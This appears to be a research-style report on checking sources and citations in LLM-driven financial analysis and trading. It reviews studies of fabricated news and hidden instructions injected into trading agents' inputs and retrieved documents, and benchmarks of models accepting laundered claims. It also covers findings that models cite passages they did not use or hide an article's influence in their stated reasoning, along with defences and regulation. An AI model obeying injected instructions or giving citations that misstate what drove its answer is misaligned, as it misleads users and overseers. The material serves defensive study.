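In February 2024, the ride-hailing company Lyft said in a press release that its profit margin would grow by 500 basis points, or five percentage points, when the correct figure was 50 basis points. The company's slide deck contained the same error, according to NBC Boston (2024). Bloomberg's *Lyft Corrects Earnings Margin Gain to 50 Basis Points From 500* (2024) reported that Lyft's shares rose by as much as 67% in after-hours trading.

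Comparing the press release with the slides would not have exposed the error, because the two agreed. Fetching the original release again would not have helped either. The finance chief's prepared remarks did contain the right figure, so checking another document from the same company can sometimes reveal an error. A simple calculation could also have raised suspicion, since Lyft's margin was 1.6% of bookings in 2023 and the release implied 6.6% for 2024, about four times as much.

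Adding more models does not make the evidence independent. Agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). If a second model checks Marlow's revenue against the same memory, it may catch the first model's misreading, but it cannot tell that the stored figure is wrong.

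### Several articles, one origin

News articles can look independent when they are not. On 7 April 2025 a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett said the president would decide. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, traced what happened next. At 10:11 a.m. a small account on X posted that Trump was considering the pause, and a much larger account repeated it two minutes later. CNBC then showed the claim on screen, and Reuters ran a story that credited CNBC.

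The White House denied the report and Reuters withdrew its story. Stock prices had already swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025).

A validator that required two established outlets would have accepted the claim once Reuters published it. Reuters credited CNBC, so software that read the attribution could have counted the two as one source. The recording of the interview would have shown what Hassett said. The larger X account's owner said the market's movement had helped convince them the headline was credible. A trading system that treats a price jump as confirmation of the news could make the same mistake, since the news may have caused the jump.

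A simple calculation shows how much copying weakens a two-source rule. Suppose each report is wrong with probability *p*, and the second report is a copy of the first with probability *c*. Then:

chance that both are wrong = p × (c + (1 − c) × p)

If each report has a 5% chance of being wrong and the reports are always independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. If half of the second reports are copies of the first, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 2.6%, roughly ten times as high.

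Near-copies are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because they sampled only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matching articles. Of the 150 linked pairs they classified, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, eight reproduced a press release and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches. The articles cover general news, so the rate for financial news may differ.

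Copies of the same report can also persuade an LLM judge to accept a false claim. Metales and colleagues gave judges false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of them after reading one report and 90% after reading three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference.

Showing the judge only one report from each group of copies worked better. In a test with claims inserted into real articles, this reduced the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from 57% to 9%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Text matching found none of the copies that a language model had reworded, so the researchers also checked whether each later article added new names and numbers. This check caught most of the reworded copies but recognised only 17% of articles in which journalists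 had reworked a shared source. It would probably miss many financial stories based on a company's press release.

### How models treat circular sources

Models often fail to account for links between sources, even when those links are visible. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios about fictional subjects, each with five pages that support a claim but all trace back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. For 96 of the scenarios, it also includes a control with at least two independent primary records. The benchmark measures how often each model presents the claim as an established fact.

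The weak origins often included an admission of guessing, so a model could reject the claim because of that wording. A second test of 100 pairs therefore used the same neutral style for every page and varied only the links. In one version of each pair, the links led back to a single origin, and in the other they led back to two.

| Model | Weak origin: accepted | Independent records: accepted | Neutral pages, one origin: accepted | Neutral pages, two origins: accepted |
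|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
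| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never accepted a claim with a weak origin in the first test, but they accepted most single-origin claims written in neutral language. Only o3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded strongly to the links, and Claude Opus 4.8 also withheld half of the claims with two origins. The neutral-language test is closer to financial news, where a false headline usually reads like a true one.

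The exact rates depend on the scenarios, and when other models wrote the scenarios, the average acceptance rate for the five OpenAI and Google models that accepted the most weak claims fell by roughly half. Every page in LaunderBench also shows its sources, but a live system would often have to infer who copied whom. On 20 documented cases of false claims that had spread this way, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12 and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted one. Newer models have since appeared, so a firm would have to test the models it uses.

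Some models can identify a weak origin, but that judgment is lost when they pass on a summary. Asked directly, GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak origins. When it then answered from only its own summary, it presented 76 of the claims as established. Attaching its label for the origin to the summary reduced that number to three. A pipeline with a shared memory should therefore store a label for each claim's origin alongside the text.

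The label itself then becomes shared evidence. When Jiao and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, to assign the labels, it marked 41 weak origins as independent. GPT-4.1-mini and three other models then used those labels to answer, and accepted the claim in 159 of 164 cases.

### Keeping model-written files out of the evidence

A model can also create a circular source by itself. Suppose an agent misreads Marlow's revenue growth as 18% and saves that figure in a summary. A second agent cites the summary, and the validator finds "18%" in the cited file. The citation passes, although the only support for the figure is the first agent's mistake.

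*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a trading workspace with a rule meant to keep the validator from relying on the same wrong evidence as the writer. The validator accepts results from approved tools and calculation software as evidence, but not files that the model has written or edited, even if their contents match a genuine result. The model can still read its notes for context, but it must link each number in its report to the tool call or calculation that produced it.

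The validator also checks that each number comes from the calculation named in the claim. The researchers tested this with 24 claims about two simulated trading strategies: eight correct, eight that gave one strategy's result as the other's, and eight invented. The validator judged all 24 correctly. A version that looked only for matching values accepted all eight swapped results. None of the claims cited a model-written file, so the test does not measure how well the rule for those files works.

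The rule would not have stopped FinVeriQA's error, because Python had calculated the AMD notes and no model had edited them. Tracking where each number came from might not have stopped it either. In Vibe-Trading, the model chooses which record to use. If it chose AMD's record for a question about NVIDIA, the numbers would still match the cited record.

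## Fabricated news and hidden instructions as evidence

FinVeriQA confused two companies by accident, but people can also plant false evidence. At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) used it to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured.

Major share indexes fell about 1% within minutes, according to KQED. Oil prices and the yield on ten-year US government bonds also dipped, the Associated Press (2013) reported. The agency denied the story at 1:12 p.m., and share prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen.

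Reuters estimated that the tweet briefly erased $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500. International Business Times explained that Reuters had multiplied the index's 0.93% fall by its total value of about $14.6 trillion. Most of this loss was on paper. Investors who sold near the bottom had lasting losses, while those who bought from them gained.

The false report never appeared on AP's news wire, which supplies other outlets, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013). A trader or a program could therefore have checked the wire and flagged the report as suspicious. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and the US Department of Justice later announced hacking charges against some of its members.

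### Fabricated news given to trading agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested whether trading agents act on false reports like this one. Their main agent makes one call to GPT-4o-mini per decision. It reads a stock's prices, technical indicators and news, then chooses to buy, sell or hold and sets the number of shares. The researchers ran about 10,000 decisions on historical data for 15 US stocks and placed no real orders. They assumed an attacker who can post publicly but cannot see or change the agent.

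For each stock, the agent made a decision based on ordinary news, then ran again with one false item added. An attack counted as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. Fabricated news succeeded in 62% of 3,750 runs. Injected instructions, which tell the model to depart from its strategy or rules, succeeded in 14% of 3,000 runs, or 16% excluding instructions that targeted tools this agent did not have. In 150 runs with nothing added, the decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

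Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's purpose. An instruction to abandon the strategy conflicts with that purpose, while a false news report is the kind of input the agent is supposed to act on.

A false item can change a decision without making it worse. In a separate test of 990 runs, false items changed 543 decisions, and 474 of those moved in the direction the item was meant to push them. In another 60, the agent cancelled a planned purchase and held instead, which a careful person might also do after an alarming report. In a replay of two months of trading in six stocks, a single false item left $10,000 accounts slightly better off, by an average of $30 or $125 depending on the item's direction. The larger danger is that many agents could read the same feed and trade the same way at once, which the replay did not model.

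The next table shows the share of decisions that changed for different models. The researchers tested three models with five of the strongest items and five stocks, and four models with 12 strong items and three stocks. A marker identified the item as adversarial in the labelled tests, while the item looked like an ordinary headline in the unlabelled test.

| Model | Five items, labelled | Twelve items, labelled | Twelve items, unlabelled |
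|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item but acted on nearly half of the unlabelled ones, so a test that labels its attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. The main 62% result also comes from labelled items and may be too low for the same reason. However, all six models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Wang and Saxena chose mostly cheap, fast models because they expect retail traders to use them.

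The researchers also compared a single agent with three teams, using eight stocks and five items. The last column measures each team against its own decision without the false item, which is fairer.

| Arrangement | Changed from the single agent's decision | Changed from the team's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | – |
| Chain: news analyst, risk evaluator, trader | 28.5% | 31.0% |
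| Star: three analysts report to an aggregator, which reports to a trader | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Debate: three analysts exchange views, then a trader decides | 74.5% | 83.5% |

In the star, the aggregator compared the false item with the other analysts' assessments and passed on a hedged summary. In the debate, the analysts tended to converge on the false story, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation.

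A team that ignored all dramatic news would score just as well as the star, so the 9% does not show that the star can tell false news from true. The researchers did not test whether the star acts on genuine breaking stories. Without the false item, it traded only one of the eight stocks.

### Support, authenticity and truth

Suppose a fabricated post says "Marlow Pumps has closed its largest factory." A model reads it and produces the signal "negative, confidence 0.9", quoting that sentence and linking to the post. An ordinary validator would accept the citation because the link works, the quotation matches the post exactly, and the post supports the claim about the right company and factory. Checking the claim against filed data would not expose the fabrication, because Marlow's latest 10-Q covers an earlier quarter.

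Only the fourth question, whether the source is true, exposes the problem. Truth is different from authenticity, which means that a document comes from the person or organisation it names.

| Document | Supports the claim taken from it | Authentic | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2013 tweet | Yes | No, because hackers wrote it | No |
| Lyft's 2024 press release with the 500-basis-point error | Yes | Yes | No |
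| An accurate report published under a false name | Yes | No | Yes |

A genuine account is also weak evidence that a post is authentic. The tweet came from AP's real account, so it would have passed a check of the account name.

A filter that reads only the text cannot reliably tell a false report from a genuine one with the same wording. Wang and Saxena found that their agent responded to surface signs of credibility, which real breaking news also has. A stricter filter therefore blocks more real news. If a feed carried 1,000 genuine breaking stories and five fabricated ones, a filter that blocked 5% of the genuine stories would lose 50 of them to stop at most five fakes. Wang and Saxena recommend reporting how many attacks a defence stops at a fixed rate of false alarms on real news, because either number alone can mislead.

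### What could stop a fabricated post

Several defences use information from outside the post. Each one costs something when genuine news breaks from a single source.

| Defence | Effect on the 2013 tweet | Cost when one source has genuine news |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated origin | Stops it, if AP signs its reports with a key the hackers do not have | The system ignores witnesses and outlets that do not sign |
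| A second independent outlet | Stops it, if no other outlet repeats the tweet as its own reporting | The system may wait hours for another reporter to confirm an exclusive |
| A ten-minute delay | Stops it, because AP's denial came within about five minutes | The system buys or sells after the price has moved |
| Human review of large orders | Gives a person time to check the wire | The firm needs reviewers whenever it trades, and they may know no more than the software |
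| A smaller limit on orders based on unconfirmed news | Reduces the loss | Reduces the gain in the same proportion |

Waiting before relying on a report works well against false reports that someone can deny quickly. The White House could say within minutes that the president was safe, but a company may need days to answer a false accusation about its accounts. A post that mentions other sources does not count as a second outlet. Some of Wang and Saxena's fabricated items falsely claimed agreement among several sources, and these changed GPT-4o-mini's decision about as often as the average fabricated item.

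A limit on order size works even when nobody can tell whether the news is true. If Marlow's trader normally places $20,000 orders and limits orders based on unconfirmed news to 10% of that, a false post can trigger only a $2,000 order. The limit protects the market less well than it protects each account, because the same post could trigger $20 million in orders across 10,000 similar accounts.

Other news in the feed does not replace these defences. For three stocks, Wang and Saxena mixed one false item with as many as 240 ordinary headlines, and it still changed every decision. None of the headlines contradicted the false item, so the test does not show what the agent would do if a reliable outlet denied the story.

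Wang and Saxena measured only one of the defences they propose, the star arrangement, in which all the analysts read the same feed. They expect firms to adopt order limits early because these need little new infrastructure. The agent's ordinary settings also affected how often attacks succeeded. In a test on five stocks, 70% of attacks succeeded under an aggressive setting and 28% under a conservative one. The conservative setting stopped every attack on three of the stocks but only 30% of attacks on the other two, which the agent already planned to buy.

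### Why the text cannot establish its own origin

A validator might try to recognise AP's reports by their style or byline. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* argues that this cannot work if an attacker can write the same text. It distinguishes three kinds of origin:

- *Claimed* origin is what the text says about its source, such as a byline.
- *Role-based* origin is the text's place in the conversation, such as a field reserved for the output of a news search.
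- *Authenticated* origin is established by something outside the text.

Bayes' rule shows why the first kind fails. After reading a report, the odds that AP wrote it are:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance that AP would write this text ÷ chance that an attacker would write it)

If an attacker is as likely as AP to produce the text, the fraction is 1 and the validator learns nothing about who wrote the text by reading it. A better language model cannot solve this, because the text does not contain that information. The role-based kind fails in the same way if the attacker's post can reach the field through the news search.

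Models are influenced by where a user says an answer came from. In arithmetic tests on nine models, users persuaded the model of a wrong answer more often when they said it came from a calculator than when they said they believed it. The median gap was 17.6 percentage points, even though the models had no evidence that anyone had used a calculator.

A signed record is more likely to be genuine because an attacker cannot produce the publisher's signature. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate this signature, a short code, from the message. A subscriber's software checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. The software has to run this check outside the model and record the result where the message's author cannot write. Otherwise, an attacker could write in a fabricated post that its signature is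 valid.

The signature shows that someone with the key approved these exact words, but the words can still be false. Lyft's mistaken release could have carried a valid signature. A thief with the key could also sign false reports, much as the hackers used AP's account. A publisher can make this harder by keeping the key separate from its social media accounts. For company filings, a validator can get similar assurance by fetching the document directly from EDGAR instead of trusting a copy.

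Checking a source also doesn't help if the model still uses it after it fails the check. In a related test on logic puzzles, eleven of twelve models correctly rejected at least 90% of invalid solutions when asked to check them. When asked to solve the puzzles with the same solutions in view, each of the twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions it had rejected. The software should therefore remove items that fail a check, rather than only warn the model about them.

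### Instructions hidden in retrieved documents

An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that the model retrieves. Such an instruction is meant to change the model's task, whereas fabricated news gives the model false evidence. For example, a hidden instruction might lead the model to omit a risk from its memo. Every remaining citation could still be accurate, so a validator that checks only the claims in the memo would not detect the omission.

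*PARSE* (Pai, 2026) describes a defence that rewrites suspicious documents before the model reads them. A language model first scores how strongly the document directs its reader to do something. If the score is below 0.5, another model paraphrases the document. Otherwise, the system labels each sentence, lists the facts, rewrites the sentences most likely to contain an instruction, and checks that the facts are still there. If any are missing, it tries once more.

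Pai tested this on 122 tasks with real documents from five fields, and 24 of the tasks used management commentary from 10-Ks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tasks and the hidden instructions, phrasing them like the professional text around them, and no person checked them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the agent under attack.

| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 122 | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
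| None | 31 (25.4%) | 91.8% |
| Marking where the retrieved text begins and ends | 23 (18.9%) | 92.6% |
| Repeating the original task after the document | 23 (18.9%) | 91.0% |
| Paraphrasing every document | 30 (24.6%) | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier | 23 (18.9%) | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 19 (15.6%) | 86.9% |

PARSE let the fewest attacks through, but the evidence that it works is weak. Its p-value of 0.014 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test, but Pai made seven comparisons, including two with simplified versions of PARSE. If none of the seven defences worked and the tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one would pass by luck. Dividing 0.05 by seven gives a stricter threshold of 0.0071, which PARSE did not meet. Llama Guard 4 met it, but the agent failed about a third of its legitimate tasks when using that defence.

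The p-value also implies that some attacks succeeded only when PARSE was used. It is consistent with 19 attacks succeeding only without PARSE and seven only with it. Marking the retrieved text let through only four more attacks than PARSE and allowed more legitimate tasks to be completed, at almost no cost. On the financial documents, PARSE cut successful attacks from eight to three and plain paraphrasing cut them to two, but 24 tasks are too few to show which works better.

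PARSE sent 59% of the documents to plain paraphrasing, which showed no clear benefit overall. Pai did not keep the results of individual trials, so it is unknown whether PARSE's improvement came from the other 41%. The documents were also at most 500 words long, far shorter than a full 10-K.

Rewriting also complicates citation checks, because an exact search of the original filing will reject a quotation from a rewritten sentence. The pipeline therefore needs to keep the original and record which sentence each rewritten one came from. PARSE also would not stop the false post about Marlow's factory, because it is designed to preserve facts and would treat the reported closure as a fact.

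### Testing whether a cited item drove the signal

A fabricated post can influence a signal even if the model never cites it. Suppose Marlow's pipeline reads a 10-Q, a news article and the false post, then cites only the 10-Q for its negative signal. The citation may be accurate, yet the model might have given a positive signal without the post.

A direct test is to remove one item at a time and run the model again:

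effect of an item = average result with all items − average result without that item

Models can give different answers to the same input, so the tester should also repeat the original run to see how much the result varies by chance. Here is an invented example:

| Evidence given to the model | Average confidence that Marlow's shares will fall |
|---|---|
| All three items | 0.80 |
| All three items, repeated | 0.78 |
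| Without the 10-Q | 0.79 |
| Without the news article | 0.77 |
| Without the post | 0.35 |

The post caused the signal, and the cited 10-Q had no measurable effect. Removing items one at a time can miss evidence that appears twice, because the remaining copy still influences the model. Copies and articles based on the same source should therefore be removed together.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran this test on a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. They removed news articles one at a time from 354 questions and averaged three answers for each version. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the model's written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original question, so a reader could not tell from it that the article had mattered. Some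 of the 107 may be due to chance, since an average of three answers can move by five points even when the article has no effect.

Added evidence was easier to spot. When the researchers inserted one misleading article into each of 489 questions, the model adopted and cited the article in 81% of them, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. A reader of the citations would usually have seen the false source, but would still have needed to recognize that it was false.

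A model may cite a document that supports its claim without having used that document to produce the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) gives the example of a model that recalls an answer from training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for citations attached after the answer was formed. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, left the original source in place, and asked the same question again.

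The citation moved to the altered passage for 14% to 15% of sentences on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third and 3% on a set of web pages. The copied words were the only change to the input, and without them the citation stayed where it was, so they caused the move. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search did no better. Their training rewarded correct answers but didn't reward citing the passage the model had used.

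Another possible explanation is that, once the passage contained the words, the model cited it because it was following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happened. Either way, overlapping words can lead a model to cite a passage that does not answer the question. In a filing, the same phrase may appear in the results for a quarter, a half-year and a single division.

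Financial researchers have begun to use similar tests. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's predicted trade or asset ranking changes when the cited evidence is removed. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of money-laundering alerts, a system that used only retrieval scored 0.57 for adjusting its explanation when key evidence was missing. Adding checks on how the decision would change under different facts raised the score to 0.76. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends treating an agent's explanation as a claim to test.

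Removing an item shows whether the signal depends on it, not whether the item is true, so a model that relied entirely on the false post and cited it would pass. The test can still reduce delays from the other defences. Before placing an order, the software can rerun the model without any unconfirmed news. If the decision stays the same, the order can go ahead without waiting for a second source. If it changes, the software can hold the order or send it to a person. Genuine exclusives would still delay an order, but only when they change the decision.

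## What financial rules require of sources and of checks

A trading system that holds back orders on unconfirmed news protects its owner. In the European Union, a firm that publishes investment recommendations also has duties to its readers, including a duty to disclose any doubt about a source. US rules are less specific about sources and focus more on how firms supervise their staff and software.

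### Sources in EU investment recommendations

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016) applies to people and companies that produce investment recommendations or pass them on. It has applied since 3 July 2016 and is still in force, with one correction from 2017. Article 3 requires the producer to:

- distinguish facts clearly from interpretations, estimates and opinions;
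- name all "substantially material" sources clearly and prominently;
- use reliable sources, or indicate clearly any doubt about one;
- label forecasts and price targets as such, and give the main assumptions behind them;
- give the date and time at which the recommendation was complete;
- substantiate the recommendation if the supervisory authority asks.

If a list of sources would be out of proportion to a short or spoken recommendation, the producer may instead state where readers can find the list for free. A two-line alert from a model could therefore link to its list of sources.

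The regulation makes no exception for model-written text. The producer must disclose its identity and the name and job title of every person involved in the recommendation, so a firm cannot list only the model as the author.

Professional producers and "experts" must also summarise their valuation method, explain what "buy" means and over what period, and list their recommendations from the previous 12 months. An expert is someone who repeatedly proposes investments and either claims financial expertise or writes so that others would reasonably assume it. Someone who posts a model's stock picks every day could meet that definition.

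A firm that passes on another producer's recommendation also has duties, and these affect pipelines that summarise brokers' research. A summary must be clear, must not mislead and must identify the original. If the firm substantially alters the recommendation, it must describe the change in detail and take on most of the producer's duties for the altered part. If a broker rates Marlow Pumps "buy, provided the new plant opens on time" and a model shortens this to "buy", the summary omits a condition that readers need, and the firm that sends it out is responsible for the omission.

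Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial supervisor, explains in *Investment recommendations* that the rules are meant to give everyone a fair chance to study and act on recommendations that others distribute. The rules therefore probably don't cover a signal that a fund uses only for its own orders.

### A recommendation with one unsupported citation

Suppose an EU bank publishes a model-written "buy" recommendation on Marlow. It says "second-quarter cash flow rose 15%" and cites the 10-Q, which reports a 15% rise over six months. The regulation does not expressly require every citation to support its claim, so whether the bank has broken the regulation depends on where the figure came from and how much the recommendation relies on it.

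If the model read the 10-Q but misread the period, the bank has named its source, and the source is reliable. But if the model took the figure from a blog and attached the 10-Q afterwards, the bank has left out a source, which is a breach if that source was material. The published text would be identical in both cases, so the bank would need a record of what the model had read to tell them apart.

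The duty to substantiate applies to the recommendation as a whole rather than to each sentence in it. Without the cash-flow claim, a "buy" recommendation might still be substantiated if it depends mostly on revenue growth, but not if it depends mostly on cash flow. Finansinspektionen says producers must also take reasonable care to present information objectively. A bank that checked periods and missed one error would have a better defence than one that published the memo unchecked, although a supervisor could still disagree.

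The duty to flag doubtful sources comes closest to addressing whether a source is true, the hardest question about a citation, but it does not require proof. If the recommendation relied on the fabricated post about Marlow's factory and the bank doubted the post, the bank would have to tell readers so. Marking the post "unconfirmed" only in the validator's log would not be enough.

### How US brokerage firms must supervise AI

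Brokerage firms in the United States must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025) describes these rules as technologically neutral. Its requirements for research and for communications with the public therefore apply to a model's draft just as they do to an analyst's.

Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. If a firm uses generative AI in that system, FINRA suggests that its procedures address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. A firm that uses an LLM judge to approve memos should therefore supervise the judge too. For example, it should know whether the judge accepts a correct number from the wrong column, as Jev sometimes did.

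FINRA defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. This definition covers more than invented sources and would include Marlow's six-month cash flow labelled as a second-quarter figure. The most common use of generative AI among FINRA's members is summarising documents and extracting information from them, so such errors are directly relevant to these firms.

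The report suggests several ways to monitor a model:

- keep logs of prompts and outputs;
- record which model version the firm used and when;
- have people review outputs;
- check regularly for errors and bias.

These are suggestions, because the report creates no new legal requirements. But FINRA expects firms to supervise outsourced work, so a firm that buys a validator from a vendor is still responsible for supervising it. FINRA's list of good practices includes assessing how vendors use generative AI and keeping an inventory of their software, including versions.

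FINRA published its report for 2027 on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) writes in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of FINRA's members have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA is concerned that AI agents can exceed their intended scope, compound hallucinated errors and leave a trail that is hard to audit. Its suggestions include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A firm that followed the last suggestion could let an agent write a signal about Marlow but not place the order.

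### US bank guidance leaves out generative AI

Banks have separate guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or unsuited to its use. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance. The new version covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

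The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as letter SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7, so any paper or sales brochure that presents SR 11-7 as current is out of date. The new guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

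Most of a citation validator falls outside this guidance. An LLM judge is excluded because it is generative AI. Exact text searches and simple sums are excluded because the definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Jev is harder to classify because it returns a probability and writes no text. It could count as a model, since the definition includes complex quantitative methods that use statistical theory to turn data into estimates.

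A bank can still use the guidance's methods, such as comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. The exclusion may not be permanent, since the agencies planned in April to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Investment analysis under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists such uses, and its fifth point covers essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* sets out the four uses in that point:

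- deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services;
- assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, except to detect fraud;
- assessing risk and setting prices for natural persons in life and health insurance;
- evaluating and classifying emergency calls.

Investment analysis is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The list's reference to "natural persons" also excludes much credit analysis (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). A signal about whether Marlow can repay its bonds is excluded because it concerns a company, unlike a credit score for Marlow's finance chief. Under the Act's preamble, systems for calculating the capital that banks and insurers must hold under EU law should not count as high-risk either (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

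A firm could still bring investment software into the high-risk category by adding a high-risk function. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system with a broad intended purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is a high-risk use, according to the law firm William Fry. A bank's credit assistant that assessed both corporate bonds and personal loans would therefore be high-risk even when used to analyze a 10-Q. The bank could avoid this by using separate systems for bonds and personal loans.

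The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to Cooley, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The deadline for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement mainly to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies and procedures for assessing compliance.

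Papers written before the amendment, including FinGround's from April 2026, could not take the final dates into account. Where they give August 2026 as the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, the deadline is now December 2027. The duties for high-risk systems may not apply to a validator for investment memos.

### Records a validator could keep

The EU regulation does not prescribe a log format, and FINRA only suggests what to log. A validator can still save most of what a firm would need to answer a supervisor's questions. The table pairs each duty or suggestion with a suitable record.

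| Duty or suggestion | Status | Record to keep | What the record does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name material sources | EU law | Identifier, version, stored copy and time of retrieval for each source | That the named sources determined the recommendation |
| Flag doubtful sources | EU law | Origin of each source, and any independent confirmation | That a source without a flag is true |
| Separate facts from opinions and label forecasts | EU law | Type of each statement, and the assumptions behind each forecast | That the assumptions are sound |
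| Give the time of completion | EU law | Time of completion and of the last check for amended filings | That the evidence is still current when someone reads it |
| Substantiate on request | EU law | Evidence and calculation for each claim, checks run, and verdict | That the verdict was right |
| Supervise the business | FINRA rule | Reviewer, time of review, evidence opened and decision | That the reviewer understood the evidence |
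| Log prompts, outputs and model versions | FINRA suggestion | Full input and output, with the versions of the model and the validator | That the model would give the same answer again |

Neither the bank guidance nor the AI Act's high-risk duties add a row.

Here is an invented log entry for the cash-flow claim in the bank's recommendation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Second-quarter cash flow rose 15% |
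| Source | Marlow Pumps 10-Q, original version, with its EDGAR filing number |
| Retrieved | 6 August, 09:14 |
| Quotation | "Cash flow rose 15%" |
| Checks run | Filing exists; quotation is exact; number is in the quotation |
| Checks not run | Period; later amendments |
| Verdict | Accepted on the first attempt |
| Reviewer | Duty analyst, approved at 09:31 |

Every entry in the log is accurate, yet the claim is unsupported because the sentence appears under a heading about six months. If the log recorded only the verdict, this false accept would look like a correct one. The list of checks not run is the most useful line for an investigator because it shows that nobody tested the period. The bank can then search its other recommendations for the same missing check.

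The retrieval time matters because evidence changes. If Marlow filed an amended 10-Q at 11:00 and the bank published at 14:00, the log would show that the bank had relied on a superseded version, but not whether the analyst knew. Searching for amendments just before publication would reduce this risk, and the bank should log that search even if it finds nothing.

The bank can also save a hash of each stored copy, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Editing the file changes the code it produces. If neither the model nor the analyst can alter the saved hash, a later match is strong evidence that the copy has not changed since retrieval. A match does not show that the document is genuine, because a false news story can be hashed in the same way.

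Of all the entries in a log, readers are most likely to overvalue the reviewer's name. An analyst who approves a 50-claim memo after 90 seconds has had less than two seconds for each claim. Recording which passages the analyst opened, and for how long, would expose such approvals. An analyst who opened every passage may still have missed the six-month heading, so the firm also needs to test its reviewers occasionally with memos that contain known errors.
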